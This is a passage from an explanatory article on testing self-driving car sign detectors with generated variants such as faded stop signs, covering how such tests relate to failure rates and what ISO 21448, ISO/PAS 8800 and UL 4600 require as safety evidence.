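Testers can find a fault with little effort before it hurts anyone. An editor can fade 100 signs in an afternoon instead of searching for real faded ones. The result also suggests a cause, which crash statistics rarely do, and the developer can repeat the same test after every software update. When Irshad and colleagues trained classifiers on generated damage, accuracy on real damaged signs improved, so such work can have practical benefits even if nobody knows how often the systems fail on the road.

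Reliability engineers can accept these test results and still object to using them to claim how safe a car is. A more powerful search will find more failures in an unchanged car, so a rising count doesn't mean that the car has become more dangerous. A falling count may mean that the developer has fixed the tested weaknesses while others remain. Time spent on a dramatic but very rare failure also leaves less time for mundane, common ones. Measuring how often the car fails requires sampling the conditions in which it drives.

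The engineers are right about rates, but developers don't need to know the rates before they look for faults. A developer who relied only on road data would learn about many weaknesses from crashes. Developers can also combine the two methods. Suppose a survey finds that 1% of stop signs in a region are badly faded. A tester drives past a random sample of 300 of these signs, and the car recognises them all. By the rule of three, the car misses at most about 1% of badly faded signs, at 95% confidence. Since these are 1% of all stop signs, they add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

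A random sample would have to include about 30,000 stop signs to contain 300 faded ones, so looking for faded signs deliberately saves a lot of driving. Variants help testers decide which conditions are worth this effort. If the detector handles fading well at every severity but often misses signs behind thin twigs, the tester should probably sample signs behind twigs first. The method gives no information about conditions that nobody has listed, and ordinary random driving is still the best way to discover those.

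### What the safety standards require

Three standards deal with this kind of evidence. None of them sets a pass mark for faded, covered or deformed objects.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. A typical case is a working camera in a system that can't recognise pale signs. The standard calls a circumstance that sets off such dangerous behaviour a triggering condition. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, and must also show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

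Tests with variants work well for known scenarios. A developer can list faded signs as a possible triggering condition, measure how the system responds at each level of fading, improve the system and test it again. For unknown scenarios, the developer needs evidence from a wide range of driving, because the variants include only changes that a person or search program has selected.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for vehicle functions that use artificial intelligence. It covers how developers derive safety requirements for a model, choose and check their data, test the model and monitor it after release. For a set of variants, this means recording how the software made them, who checked the labels and which part of the operating domain they represent. If the set contains no signs photographed at night, a good result on it can't show that the model meets a requirement about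 driving at night.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that a car stops at every stop sign people can read. Tests on variants could support a narrower claim, that the detector recognises such signs up to a stated level of fading. The developer would then need separate evidence that edited signs resemble real ones, that worse fading is rare, and that the car responds correctly once it has recognised a sign.

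The standard also requires developers to keep checking these claims after release. Suppose the safety case assumes that the camera misses one stop sign in 10,000. The cars can compare what the camera reports with the signs on their stored maps, and people can check the disagreements to rule out map errors. If the camera turns out to miss one sign in 1,000, the assumption was wrong, and the developer has to find out which signs it misses. Photographs of those signs can become the seed images for the next round of tests.
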